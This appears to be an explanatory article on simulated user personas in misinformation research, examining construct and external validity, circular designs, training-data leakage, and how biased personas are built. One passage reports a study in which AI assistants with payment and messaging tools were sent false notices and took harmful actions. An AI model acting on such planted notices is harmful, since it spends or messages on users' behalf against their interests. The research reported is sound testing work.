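# Simulated user personas in misinformation research: validity and circularity

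## What simulated users are and what misinformation studies measure

A simulated user persona is a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that researchers prompt or train to answer and act as a user with stated traits. Researchers who study misinformation use personas in place of survey respondents and social media users. They show the persona false claims, then record which claims it rates as true, which it says it would share, or what a platform then shows it. Whether these records reveal anything about people is disputed, and much of the dispute is about what a given study measured.

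Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) used a typical design in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*. They began with three surveys that 1,571 people in the United States and South Korea had already answered. For each respondent, they wrote a profile covering demographics, attitudes such as trust in science, and the people the respondent talks to. They gave the profile to a language model, told it to answer as that person, and presented a false claim, such as that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals. One prompt asked how accurate the claim was on a scale from 1 to 7. A separate prompt with the same profile and claim asked how willing the person would be to share it with friends or family. The real respondents had answered the same questions, so each simulated answer could be compared with a human one.

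Profiles vary widely in how much they contain. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) describes its simulated Twitter/X users by little more than a name, age, gender and education. *BeliefSim* (Borah, Khan and colleagues, 2026) adds the answers that the persona's demographic group most often gave to World Values Survey questions, such as how important religion is in life. The model uses patterns in its training text to fill in whatever the profile leaves out.

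In many studies, researchers also want the persona to have a particular weakness, such as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept what fits one's existing views. They can describe the bias in the prompt and instruct the model to show it, alter the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes as it processes text), or train the model further on examples of biased answers. Liu, Shang and Jin (2025) offer all three methods in their toolkit, *CoBRA*. They define a cognitive bias purely by the pattern of responses in classic psychology experiments, and add that a model can reproduce the pattern without having anything like the human bias inside it.

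### Exposure, belief, sharing and discernment

Misinformation exposure means only contact with a false or misleading claim. In the Bluetooth design, the researchers fix exposure by showing each persona every claim in its survey. On a real platform, exposure depends on the feed and on whom the user follows. Exposure alone can raise later belief in a false claim. *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* gives this finding as a reason for trying to reduce sharing.

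Nearly all of these studies measure belief as a rating of how accurate a claim is. The word needs some care when applied to a language model. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's credibility score as an expressed rating and makes no claim about an internal belief. Sharing is usually a stated intention in surveys and an observable act on platforms.

Susceptibility is how likely someone is to believe or share a false claim after encountering it. Borah, Khan and colleagues count only belief, while Choi and colleagues count belief and willingness to share, so two papers that report "susceptibility" may have measured different things.

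Discernment is how much more someone believes (or shares) true claims than false ones. *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* (Guay, Berinsky and colleagues, 2023) computes it as the mean rating of true items minus the mean rating of false items. The table applies that formula to invented accuracy ratings for three readers, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Reader | True headline A | True headline B | False headline C | False headline D | Mean, true | Mean, false | Discernment |
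|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Doubtful | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Careful | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 4 |

A study that asked only about the false headlines would find the doubtful and careful readers equally resistant, even though the doubtful reader rejects nearly everything and is no better than the trusting reader at telling true from false. Tests of interventions can mislead in the same way. A warning label that turned the trusting reader into the doubtful one would cut belief in false headlines by four points without changing discernment. When Guay and colleagues reanalysed data from seven studies, they found interventions that significantly lowered ratings of false content but had no effect on discernment, because ratings of true content fell just as much. They recommend reporting discernment first and then its two components.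 They also point out that simply subtracting one component from the other treats believing a falsehood as exactly as harmful as believing a truth is beneficial, which a researcher may have reasons to reject.

The Bluetooth design contains only false claims, so it can measure susceptibility but cannot distinguish a gullible persona from one that agrees with everything.

People distinguish true news from false fairly well when asked to. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 experimental articles with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference, and erred slightly more towards doubting true stories than believing false ones. Whether a story suited the reader's politics had no significant effect on discernment, but readers were markedly more sceptical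 of stories from the other side, both true and false. A persona with an engineered partisan bias should reproduce this pattern, which it won't do if it simply believes every falsehood that favours its party.

### Why belief and sharing come apart in people

In the three human surveys that Choi and colleagues used, belief in a false claim and willingness to share it were positively but loosely correlated. The rank correlation was 0.61 for public health, 0.42 for climate change and 0.34 for pandemic politics, where 1 would mean that the two measures put people in the same order.

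An experiment from March 2020 shows the gap more clearly. In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2020) showed 853 Americans 15 true and 15 false headlines about the virus. They randomly assigned participants either to judge whether each headline was accurate or to say whether they would consider sharing it. Accuracy judgments differed substantially between true and false headlines (0.66 standard deviations), but willingness to share differed very little (0.12). For false headlines, 32.4% more people were willing to share than thought the headline accurate.

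One explanation is inattention. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, set it out as a model of the value someone expects from sharing a post. With accuracy and one rival attraction, say political fit, the model reduces to

U = −a₁β₁F + a₂β₂C

F is how misleading the post is, and C is how well it fits the reader's politics. The β terms are preferences. β₁ is how much the reader dislikes spreading falsehoods, and β₂ is how much they like posts that suit their side. The a terms are attention, and each is either 1 or 0. For example, a reader might see a false, politically welcome post (F = 1, C = 1). They care twice as much about accuracy as about politics (β₁ = 2, β₂ = 1) but can attend to only one of them at a time. Sharing is worth −2 if they attend to accuracy and +1 if they attend to politics, so they are more likely to share the post in the second case, even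 though their preferences are the same in both.

In 20 experiments with 26,863 American participants, prompts that drew attention to accuracy raised sharing discernment by 72% relative to control groups. Asking people how funny a headline was had no such effect. This is good evidence that inattention explains part of the gap. If people shared falsehoods knowingly, to provoke or to signal loyalty, as the rival account holds, accuracy prompts should have no effect. Pennycook and Rand concede, though, that they cannot tell whether the few accounts that spread most misinformation are represented in their samples.

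Both explanations pose a problem for simulation, because a persona that answers one question about one claim has no feed competing for its attention and no friends to impress. If its answers about belief and sharing diverge as a person's do, the divergence must come from what the model has learned about how people behave.

### Why researchers want substitutes

Researchers use simulated users partly for ethical reasons. Misinformation experiments expose people to false claims, and the usual remedy of telling participants the truth in a debrief at the end can fail. In *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) reran a well-known experiment on COVID-19 vaccine misinformation. Vaccine hesitancy was 14.3 percentage points higher than in the placebo group immediately after participants saw the false content, and still 8.4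 points higher among those who received a standard debrief before answering.

Better debriefs exist. When Clayton and colleagues added a prompt fact-check and made participants tick a box to acknowledge that they had seen false information, belief accuracy improved by more than two points on a seven-point scale. Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, followed up 1,547 people a week after a detailed debrief and found that false beliefs had declined. The content of the debrief appears to matter: in the experiment behind *Debriefings in Misinformation Research Should Include Fact-Checks to Reduce False Beliefs*, with 896 participants, only the version with specific fact-checks significantly reduced belief in false news, and the standard version slightly reduced belief in true news. So for ordinary survey experiments the ethical case for replacing people is weaker than it first looks,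 at least where researchers debrief properly. Many may not. Greene, de Saint Laurent and colleagues (2022), in *Best practices for ethical conduct of misinformation research*, found that fewer than 30% of misinformation papers report any debriefing at all. The ethical case is stronger for live platforms, where planting falsehoods as an experiment is unacceptable according to *Are we willing to share what we believe is true?*

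Studies with human participants also take money and time. Choi and colleagues put participant payments for their three surveys at about $15,000, which is modest, but the cost grows with every new claim, country or intervention. Borah, Khan and colleagues observe that slow data collection tends to confine research to snapshots of a single episode such as the pandemic. A simulation can run several interventions side by side in the same environment before anyone pays for a human trial. Li and colleagues justify theirs on these grounds and describe it as a sandbox that supplements human experiments rather than replacing them.

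The hardest constraint is access to platforms. Testing a platform feature in the real world generally requires the platform's collaboration, which is rare, according to *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the workarounds open to outsiders, notes that platforms constantly run experiments on their own users but seldom disclose them. Browser extensions can rearrange what a volunteer sees. Mock platforms allow tight control but are less realistic. Open networks such as Bluesky let outsiders build and test feeds for real users, though only on those networks. Simulation scales more easily than most of these methods, but Condom-Tibau and colleagues judge that it relies on strong and often untestable assumptions.

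### Two uses of a persona

How much those assumptions matter depends on how a study uses the persona. In one kind of study, the persona stands in for a person, and its reaction is the result. In *Persuasion at Play*, Borah, Mihalcea and Perez-Rosas (2026) exposed personas from different demographic groups to misinformation and reported differences of up to 15 percentage points between groups in how correctly they judged it. Li and colleagues studied news rather than falsehoods, using 13,835 agents that read feeds of real Twitter/X posts. Moving two news posts to the top of the feed raised predicted engagement with news about sixtyfold, from 0.027 to 1.618 actions per step. These results matter for policy only if people would react in much the same way, and fluent role-play is no evidence that they would. In *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, Li and Tao (2026)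 argue that an agent can produce a convincing transcript from the wrong decision process.

In the other kind of study, the persona is a test input, and the result is what a chatbot or feed shows it. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 agents on X in the weeks after the 2024 US presidential election, with 80 accounts for each of 14 personas. All accounts for a persona followed the same behavioural prompt, but some declared a different age, gender or location to the platform. The study found that X's algorithmic feed amplified toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts relative to the chronological feed. Simpler automated accounts can also be used for this kind of study. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) describes automated browsers designed to visit 20 political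 or misleading news articles each and then collect the videos YouTube recommends. Both studies measure exposure, which the Bluetooth design fixes in advance.

A simulated user can be a useful test input without accurately representing a real person. Morosini and colleagues argue that any biases in the language model will cancel out when they compare two accounts with the same persona. This argument supports comparisons between a declared 25-year-old and a declared 55-year-old, but not claims about what real conservatives see on X. The feed responds to likes and follows, so those claims would require the persona's likes and follows to resemble those of real conservatives.

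### Construct, internal and external validity

A measure has construct validity if it captures what it is named after. Experiments on the gap between belief and sharing commonly ask participants whether a *claim* is accurate "to the best of your knowledge", but ask whether they would consider sharing a *story*. *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions* reports that people's sharing answers separated accurate from inaccurate items better when the sharing question asked about claims and included "to the best of your knowledge", while varying the wording did not change their accuracy answers. Some of what studies interpret as inattention may therefore result from the question's wording, and a persona that matched the human sharing scores would have reproduced that effect too.

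A study has internal validity if the intervention, and nothing else, caused the difference between its experimental conditions. Kanaan and colleagues sent false notices to five AI models acting as assistants, with simulated tools for making payments and sending messages. In one condition, the model first rated how credible the notice was. Without that step, harmful actions were 15 percentage points more frequent on average, so asking for the rating changed the behaviour under study. If a test of warning labels asked for a rating only in the labelled condition, the effect of the question would look like an effect of the label. Choi and colleagues avoided a related problem by asking about belief and sharing in separate prompts.

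External validity is whether a result carries over to real people and settings. Laboratory studies repeatedly found that a short video helps viewers recognise manipulation, but those studies made sure that every participant watched it. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* describes field studies of the video on Twitter/X, where only about a quarter of the users exposed to it watched, perhaps too few for an effect to appear. Simulations tend to resemble the laboratory in this respect. In Li and colleagues' study, each agent receives its whole feed of 40 posts in a single pass, so no agent scrolls past the intervention before it has loaded.

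## When a simulation only returns what was built into it

Simulations can also fail in a way that laboratory experiments rarely do, because the researchers write the participants as well as the questions. Suppose a team wants to know whether confirmation bias makes people believe false political headlines. The team instructs a persona to have confirmation bias, then shows it false headlines that suit its politics. The persona accepts them, and the team reports that confirmation bias drives belief in false headlines.

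A study's claim is circular when it presents as a finding an effect that the design of the persona already guaranteed. A persona instructed to show a bias would give the same answers if real readers had no such bias, so its answers show that the model can follow an instruction but are no evidence about real readers. The same simulation may be sound if it is described more modestly. One way to detect circularity is to ask whether the study would have found the same thing if people were quite unlike what its designers expected. If so, it did not test anything about people.

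### How the result gets in

Sometimes the effect is written into the prompt. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of language-model simulations, quotes a fake-news study whose prompt told agents they were "more inclined to believe information aligning with your pre-existing beliefs". The audit counts an instruction as steering if the simulation would still run without it but the reported phenomenon would plausibly disappear. Under this rule, an experiment on anchoring (the pull of an arbitrary number on a later estimate) can show the persona a number but cannot tell it to pay attention to that number.

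Researchers can also write an intervention into the prompt. Li and Tao point out that many real interventions work by changing exposure or incentives, as when a platform shows misinformation to fewer people. A simulation without a feed cannot reduce exposure this way, so researchers may represent the policy as an extra instruction to the persona, which describes the policy's effect instead of testing it.

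Survey data can also become instructions for a persona. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, built personas from the 2020 American National Election Studies, a large US survey that asks people to rate parties and public figures on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. They turned ratings of 10 or less into statements that the persona hates that party or person, and ratings of 90 or more into statements of love. They then asked the personas the same thermometer questions. Unsurprisingly, the personas much preferred their own party, and the gap between their ratings of the two parties was 15 points wider than among the real respondents. The persona design had therefore determined the direction of the result and exaggerated its size.

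Each measure responded mainly to the sentence in the persona description that resembled it. Deleting the love and hate statements reduced the gap to the survey's value but had almost no effect on whether personas called their opponents selfish or dishonest. Those answers shifted only when the researchers also deleted the sentence naming the persona's party.

The same sentences affected whom the agents followed when 500 of them interacted on a simulated version of Twitter. With the full personas, almost no agents followed anyone from the other party. When the researchers removed the love and hate statements and the party label, many more ties crossed party lines. Removing the same information only from the public biographies that other agents could read made little difference, which suggests the private instructions were the cause. A team that had run only the full version might have blamed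 the platform for the segregation.

A match with calibration data is not evidence that a simulation is valid if the researchers adjusted the persona, for example by deleting sentences, until they got that match. To bring Democratic agents close to the 21.5% of ties that cross party lines among US state legislators on Twitter, Michailidis and colleagues also had to delete the persona's past vote, and by then the thermometer gap had fallen below the survey's. No version fitted every benchmark. They advise using such deletions to test how fragile a conclusion is, not to find the correct persona.

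Testing on a second measure helps only if that measure differs enough from the first. CoBRA, the toolkit by Liu and colleagues, sets a model's bias using one classic experiment and checks it with another experiment on the same bias. Success shows that the setting carries over between scenarios within a model, but neither stage uses human answers.

Borah, Khan and colleagues also used closely related items. They gave some personas two of a real participant's judgments of claims, then had them predict that participant's judgment of another claim from the same dataset. The prediction could still fail, because a person had supplied the answer, and it partly did. The participant's own earlier judgments helped less than the typical survey answers of the participant's demographic group. For the survey-based personas, the headline results come from whichever of seven kinds of belief scored highest.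 That choice can bring back some circularity and may account for part of the reported gain. On the larger dataset, the gain over a model with no persona was only about two percentage points.

### When the model has read the study

Even a neutral prompt can produce a built-in result, because language models are trained on the scientific literature. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised this objection to a simulation of how social conventions form. Pairs of agents repeatedly chose from a list of letters, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they did not, and the whole population eventually settled on one letter. Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models and asked each one ten times whether it recalled a known theory. Most identified it as a coordination game and repeating a successful choice as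 the best move, though fewer predicted that everyone would converge. The published outcome would look the same whether the agents were organising themselves or reproducing a result from their training data. Barrie and Törnberg also found that, after a success, the code limited each agent's options to the last matched letter, which made further agreement more likely whatever the model did.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), the simulation's creators defend the cut in options as a standard part of the game and argue that recognising a game does not prove that a model recalled its outcome. The literature does not specify which letter agents should pick. The models also assumed they had a single partner. If every pair had kept using its first successful letter, as the models recommended when asked,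 different pairs would have settled on different letters and the population would never have agreed. Small groups of committed agents could also overturn an established convention, which is hard to explain if the agents were following a memorised script.

This is a good defence of that particular game, but it doesn't transfer well to misinformation. Flint Ashery and colleagues chose the game because it has no expected answer, and they concede that recall may spoil tests that use a well-known game. Their example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer. When they informally asked models about their choices, most models' responses cited published research as the basis.

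As with the ultimatum game, the literature already reports the direction of the effects in misinformation experiments. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 simulations. For some, the evidence of realism was that political fake news spread faster than other kinds, or that personality traits predicted sharing as they had in earlier studies of people. A model trained on those studies could produce the same results simply by reproducing what they reported.

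Models do not automatically reproduce known findings, however. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tested four small models for the illusory truth effect, the tendency of repeated claims to seem truer. They collected 336,000 ratings of 100 statements. Repetition raised Gemma's ratings of truth specifically, but raised Qwen's ratings on everything, including how interesting the statements were. GPT-5-nano showed no gain in truth and some scepticism towards repeated content, while Llama showed a small gain in truth and a fall in its other ratings. The effect is famous, so all four models should have shown it if they were simply reciting the literature. But because the results varied by model, researchers could also build in a result through their choice of model. Larger models may also recall more. In *The PIMMUR Principles*, six frontier models identified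 the experiment behind a simulation's instructions in 65.2% of cases.

Validation can also be circular, when researchers check a simulation against another model instead of against people. Larooij and Törnberg found studies that used GPT-4 to judge whether simulated conversations were realistic, and others that compared their output with an earlier simulation. Such a comparison is only as good as the evidence for the earlier simulation. Two language models trained on similar text may misrepresent elderly conservatives, for example, in the same way, and their agreement would then look like confirmation.

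### How a bias setting can decide the advice

An invented example shows how much can depend on one assumption. Suppose that the probability of believing a false headline that suits the reader's politics is

belief = 0.30 + 0.40b

where b is the strength of the persona's confirmation bias, from 0 to 1. A platform can afford one of two interventions. A warning label halves b, while a reminder to think about accuracy lowers belief by 0.05 whatever b is. The label therefore lowers belief by half of 0.40b, or 0.20b.

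| Bias setting b | No intervention | With label | With reminder | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.29 | Reminder |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.35 | Tie |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | Label |

The label lowers belief by 0.20b, while the reminder lowers it by 0.05 whatever the value of b, so the label does better only when b is above 0.25. At b = 0.5 the label lowers belief by 0.10, but at b = 0.1 it lowers belief by only 0.02. Two teams could run the same simulation without an error, choose different values of b, and give the platform opposite advice. Using identical personas in both conditions does not prevent this, because the label's effect still depends on b.

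Choosing b to match human data doesn't necessarily show which intervention works better, because two formulas can fit the same data and favor different interventions. Suppose a survey finds that people believe such headlines half the time. Setting b = 0.5 reproduces that figure exactly, but so does a different formula, belief = 0.46 + 0.40b, with b = 0.1. In the second version, people are fairly gullible about everything and only slightly biased, so the label again lowers belief by just 0.02 and the reminder works better.

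A held-out outcome could distinguish the two versions. If the bias doesn't affect headlines without a political slant, the first version predicts that people will believe 30% of the false ones, and the second predicts 46%. Testing the label directly on people would be better still.

A language-model simulation does not state this formula explicitly. The setting is implicit in phrases such as "you are somewhat distrustful of the other party", and their effect depends on the model. Li and Tao warn that small changes in a persona's wording can shift behaviour enough to produce spurious treatment effects when researchers compare interventions.

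### What agent-based modelling can defend

Researchers who build simulations can fairly reply that simulations are meant to rest on assumptions. Agent-based models, in which many simulated individuals follow rules and interact, have always worked this way. The classic case, Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, places households on a grid and gives each a preference for having at least a certain share of similar neighbours. Even when this preference is mild, starkly segregated neighbourhoods form. The segregation results from many households moving in response to one another, and was not itself built into the model. Joshua Epstein, a leading advocate of the method, argued from models of this kind that generating a pattern from a set of rules shows that those rules are sufficient to produce it.

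Biased personas can support the same kind of conclusion. A researcher may legitimately say that if users were this biased, a false story would reach most of a network before a correction caught up with it. Even *The PIMMUR Principles*, which is strict about steering, accepts built-in traits when they are part of the research question. Making most agents highly selfish would spoil a general study of how people contribute to a shared fund, but would suit a study of how selfish people behave in that situation.

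A simulation's result is more informative the further it goes beyond the assumptions built into it. In Schelling's model, a mild individual preference produces a strong collective pattern that few people would have guessed. When a persona is prompted to favour congenial headlines and then does so, the result only repeats the prompt. The emotional contagion result that Liu and colleagues report is close to this, since agents with a stronger tendency to go along with others also caught more of the mood of the posts they read.

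An engineered bias is also useful as a positive control, a case where researchers know the effect is present and check that their instrument detects it. For example, a team designing a questionnaire to measure partisan bias in belief could prompt one persona to favour its own party's headlines and another to agree with everything, then check whether the scores distinguish the two. If they don't, the team needs to revise the questionnaire. Building in the effect is not a problem here, because the finding is about the questionnaire.

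None of this shows what people are like. Larooij and Törnberg stress that agent-based models offer sufficient, not necessary, explanations, since different mechanisms can produce the same pattern. They note that Schelling's model made segregation seem a natural result of individual preferences but left out structural racism and redlining, the denial of mortgages and services to minority neighbourhoods. A map of a segregated city cannot show which cause produced the segregation, just as the survey figure of one half could not determine the value of b.

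Sufficiency also leaves open the question of prevalence, meaning how common a trait is among real users. Suppose, in the original formula, that one user in ten has a strong bias of b = 0.9 and everyone else has b = 0.1. A persona with b = 0.9 represents that minority perfectly, and for them the label lowers belief by 0.18. Across all users, however, the average b is only 0.18, so the label lowers belief by 0.036, which is less than the reminder does. The simulation of the biased user is correct, but it would be a mistake to treat that user as typical. To recommend the label, a researcher needs both the conditional claim and evidence from real people that enough users are that biased.

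The defence is weaker for language models than for Schelling's grid in another way. Anyone can read his rule, change the threshold and watch what happens. Larooij and Törnberg argue that simulations built on language models lose this clarity because the mechanism inside the model is hard to isolate. A model told to be a strong Democrat also draws on whatever it associates with strong Democrats. Michailidis and colleagues tried to dilute the politics in their personas by telling half that they loved soccer and half that they hated it, but political polarisation did not change. The researchers had assigned no weights to the statements, yet the model gave the political ones far more influence.

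Even the "if" in a conditional claim can be unclear, because "if users were this biased" may mean "if users behaved as this model does when given this prompt". Repeating the simulation with other models and other wordings helps to show which reading is right. The polarisation results held across four models, which makes the conditional claim stronger. The illusory truth results did not hold across models, so any conclusion drawn from a single model would have to name that model.

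### When the outcome is another system's behaviour

Circularity is much less of a problem when researchers use personas to test a chatbot or feed and measure how that system responds. Researchers can instruct a persona to click on conspiracy videos, but they don't control what YouTube's algorithm recommends next. In the audit of X by Morosini and colleagues, the algorithmic feed could have amplified left-leaning posts, or favoured neither side, with the same persona prompts. The prompts did not determine that result in advance, as they do when a study measures whether personas believe headlines that match their assigned views.

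A simulation's results can still partly repeat its inputs. A persona that likes only right-wing posts will see more of them on almost any feed that responds to likes, so that result alone is weak evidence about the platform. Comparing the feed with a chronological one for the same account is more informative, because the persona's choice of whom to follow affects both feeds. A study also becomes circular if the researchers write the recommendation algorithm themselves, or if the same model plays the user, the chatbot and the judge of their conversation.

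Representativeness remains a problem even when the system under test is real. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chatbot endorses a false claim in 30% of conversations with a strongly biased persona and in 2% of conversations with other personas. This proves that the failure exists, and a developer could start fixing it without knowing who the real users are. But the overall rate depends on how many of them resemble the biased persona. If 1% do, the chatbot endorses the claim in about 2.3% of all conversations, and if 20% do, it endorses the claim in 7.6%. Both estimates also assume that biased people write to chatbots as the persona does, when a real user might ask one blunt question and leave.

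## How biased personas are built

Some ways of giving a persona a bias determine more of the result in advance than others. A model told only that it is a conservative could still react to a false headline in many ways. If researchers also tell it to play down whatever conservatives dislike, or adjust it until it reaches a chosen score on a test of bias, they have already determined part of its reaction.

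### Identity labels

Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, changed only a word or two between personas. They told six small language models to answer as a "typical", "left-leaning" or "right-leaning" social media user, and to rate from 1 to 5 how likely that user was to endorse a message. The messages included 7,730 tweets from the start of the Russia-Ukraine war, half of which used slogans, name-calling, loaded language or an appeal to fear. The table shows the estimated average ratings for the tweets.

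| Persona | Tweets without these techniques | Tweets with them |
|---|---|---|
| Typical user | 2.92 | 2.10 |
| Left-leaning user | 3.36 | 2.41 |
| Right-leaning user | 3.43 | 3.43 |

The two partisan personas rated the plain tweets almost identically, but the right-leaning one rated the persuasive tweets a point higher. The prompt did not mention name-calling or loaded language, so this gap came from whatever the models associate with the two labels.

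This gap could reflect a real difference between left- and right-leaning users, a stereotype, or the choice of tweets, if the emotive ones happened to favour positions that the models link with the right. No people rated the messages, so the data cannot show which explanation is correct. The gap was half as large with extracts from news articles on more varied topics. Both partisan labels also raised ratings of the plain tweets by about half a point, compared with the typical user. Researchers who tested only persuasive messages might therefore conclude that partisans are susceptible to propaganda, when the label had made the persona more willing to endorse ordinary tweets too.

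Dash and colleagues (2025) concluded that models with an assigned identity, such as a political affiliation, show human-like motivated reasoning, which means reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reason this way without a persona. They ran ten models through four political opinion experiments that had originally involved 8,558 people. In one of the original experiments, people moved towards their party's position when they expected to have to justify their party affiliation later. No model closely matched the human results in any experiment. GPT-4o mini's results had a moderate rank correlation with the human results in one experiment (0.53) and a weak negative one in another (−0.26). Several models declined to answer so often that the researchers dropped them from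 some comparisons. The partisanship of a persona with a political label is therefore more likely to come from what the model has learned about partisans than from a general tendency to defend a side.

Labels also give personas traits that researchers didn't specify. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) found that four recent models attributed more negative emotions to Black personas than to White ones reading the same headlines. In *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), which tested older models, a physically disabled persona scored 33% lower on average in reasoning tests than an able-bodied one. Judging whether a headline is true takes some reasoning, so a disabled persona could look more susceptible to misinformation simply because the model reproduced a stereotype of incompetence.

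Models can agree with each other and still be wrong about real readers. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) used a language model to rewrite liberal headlines so that conservatives would trust them more, then simulated readers with six models. In all six, the rewriting appeared to work best on people who identified strongly with their political group. Among real readers, a different psychological profile predicted who responded. When a prompt gives a persona only a label, the result is therefore a hypothesis about people. It is more useful than a result determined by the prompt, because human data can still prove it wrong.

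### Written instructions

Maurya, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*, wrote much fuller prompts. They gave GPT-4o 21 personas, including a young parent, a conservative religious leader, a sensationalist news agency and a medical expert, and told each one how to handle information. The agents worked in chains of 30. The first agent rewrote a short news article, and each later agent rewrote the previous agent's version. In one experiment, every agent in a chain had the same persona. In another, the researchers mixed the personas at random, using each at most twice per chain. They ran every chain on ten articles.

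A separate model, the auditor, wrote ten factual questions about each original article. After every rewrite, it checked how many answers a reader could still recover. The misinformation index is the number lost, from 0 to 10, and a chain's score is the average over its rewrites. For example, a chain missing four answers after each of the first ten rewrites and seven after each of the other 20 would score (10 × 4 + 20 × 7) / 30 = 6. The researchers called a score of up to 1 a "factual error", a score above 1 and up to 3 a "lie", and anything higher "propaganda".

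When every agent in a chain had the same persona, 66 of the 210 combinations of persona and article reached the propaganda level. The young parent had the worst average, 5.48. The neutral news agency, the investigative journalist and the medical and technology experts were among the most faithful. In the mixed chains, 179 of 210 combinations reached the propaganda level. Maurya and colleagues conclude that personas with a strong identity or ideology accelerate misinformation, experts slow it down, and mixed audiences can quickly turn small distortions into severe ones.

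The prompts largely implied the contrast between ideologues and experts. The researchers told the young parent to "remove or downplay anything that could be considered inappropriate or harmful". They told the religious leader to do the same with content that contradicted the leader's beliefs, and the left- and right-wing personas to downplay the other side's themes. They asked the neutral agency for factual accuracy and the medical expert for content free from misinformation. The index counts a missing fact as misinformation, so personas told to leave things out were likely to score worse than personas told to be accurate.

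One of the articles reported that murder and manslaughter had fallen by 11.6% in the United States and rape by 9.4%. A parent who left such figures out of a version for children would not be saying anything false, but the chain would count as propaganda if four of the auditor's answers were missing from every version.

Some personas did not behave as their prompts suggested. The researchers told a persona with little education that it might misunderstand ideas and slightly distort them, yet it was among the most faithful. A persona instructed to stir up conflict also preserved more facts than the young parent. These results may reflect how the index works more than how people behave. The auditor checks only facts from the original article, so an agent can add an inflammatory falsehood without affecting the index as long as those facts survive.

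The result for mixed chains is more interesting because it wasn't written into any prompt, but arithmetic explains a good part of it. Eight of the 21 personas averaged above 3 when they worked alone. The other 13 could fill at most 26 of the 30 places, so every mixed chain included at least four agents with personas from the worst eight. Each agent saw only the previous version, so facts that one agent cut were hard for later agents to restore. A mixed chain therefore tends to lose whatever any of its members would cut. People who share a post often pass on the original, so this kind of loss may be less common on a real platform.

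The measure also seems noisy. In some mixed chains the index fell from 5 back to 1 or 0, which suggests that the auditor was inconsistent or that GPT-4o filled gaps from its own knowledge. A chain of agents told only to rewrite the article would have shown how much of the loss the personas caused, but all 21 personas had a goal. The researchers describe their personas as having rules about whom to trust, but none of the prompts includes an instruction to trust one source over another.

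The study does show that GPT-4o keeps following instructions about what to emphasise and omit over a long chain of rewrites. Maurya and colleagues advise marketing teams to validate such simulations against human data.

### A measured dial

Liu and colleagues built CoBRA to let researchers set a bias as a number. A pilot experiment showed why verbal descriptions might not be enough. It used the Asian disease problem, a classic test of the framing effect. People show this effect when they react differently to the same outcome depending on whether the wording stresses gains or losses. Four models answered as an economics professor, as a pharmacy shopkeeper and with no description. In each condition, each model answered 15 versions of the problem ten times, for 150 responses. Earlier work suggested that economists would be less prone to framing. In the table, a higher score means a stronger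 preference for the positively worded option.

| Model | Economist | Shopkeeper | No description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 28.7 | 62.0 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 40.0 | 34.0 | 56.7 |
| Gemma2 9B | 27.3 | 41.3 | 19.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.3 | 59.3 | 68.0 |

Only GPT-4o mini behaved as expected. In the other three models, the economist's answers were so close to the shopkeeper's that the researchers counted them as equivalent. As in the tests of the illusory truth effect, a study's conclusion would have depended on which model it used.

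CoBRA measures four biases with its Cognitive Bias Index. The index has two tests for each bias, both based on classic experiments that Liu and colleagues adapted into multiple-choice questions.

| Bias | Tests |
|---|---|
| Authority effect: giving extra weight to authority figures | Milgram's obedience study; the Stanford prison experiment |
| Bandwagon effect: following the majority | Asch's line-judging study; a study of hotel guests reusing towels |
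| Confirmation bias: favouring evidence for one's existing view | Wason's card-selection task; choosing articles on a disputed topic |
| Framing effect: reacting to the wording of an outcome | The Asian disease problem; a decision about insurance |

Every question has five answers, worth from 4 points for the most biased to 0 for the least. The index for a test is the model's expected score, averaged over n versions of the question:

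CBI = (1/n) Σᵢ (4p₁ᵢ + 3p₂ᵢ + 2p₃ᵢ + p₄ᵢ)

Here p₁ᵢ is the probability that the model picks the most biased answer to version i, p₂ᵢ the probability of the next most biased, and so on. A model that gives the five answers, in that order, probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05 scores 1.6 + 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.05 = 2.95 on that version.

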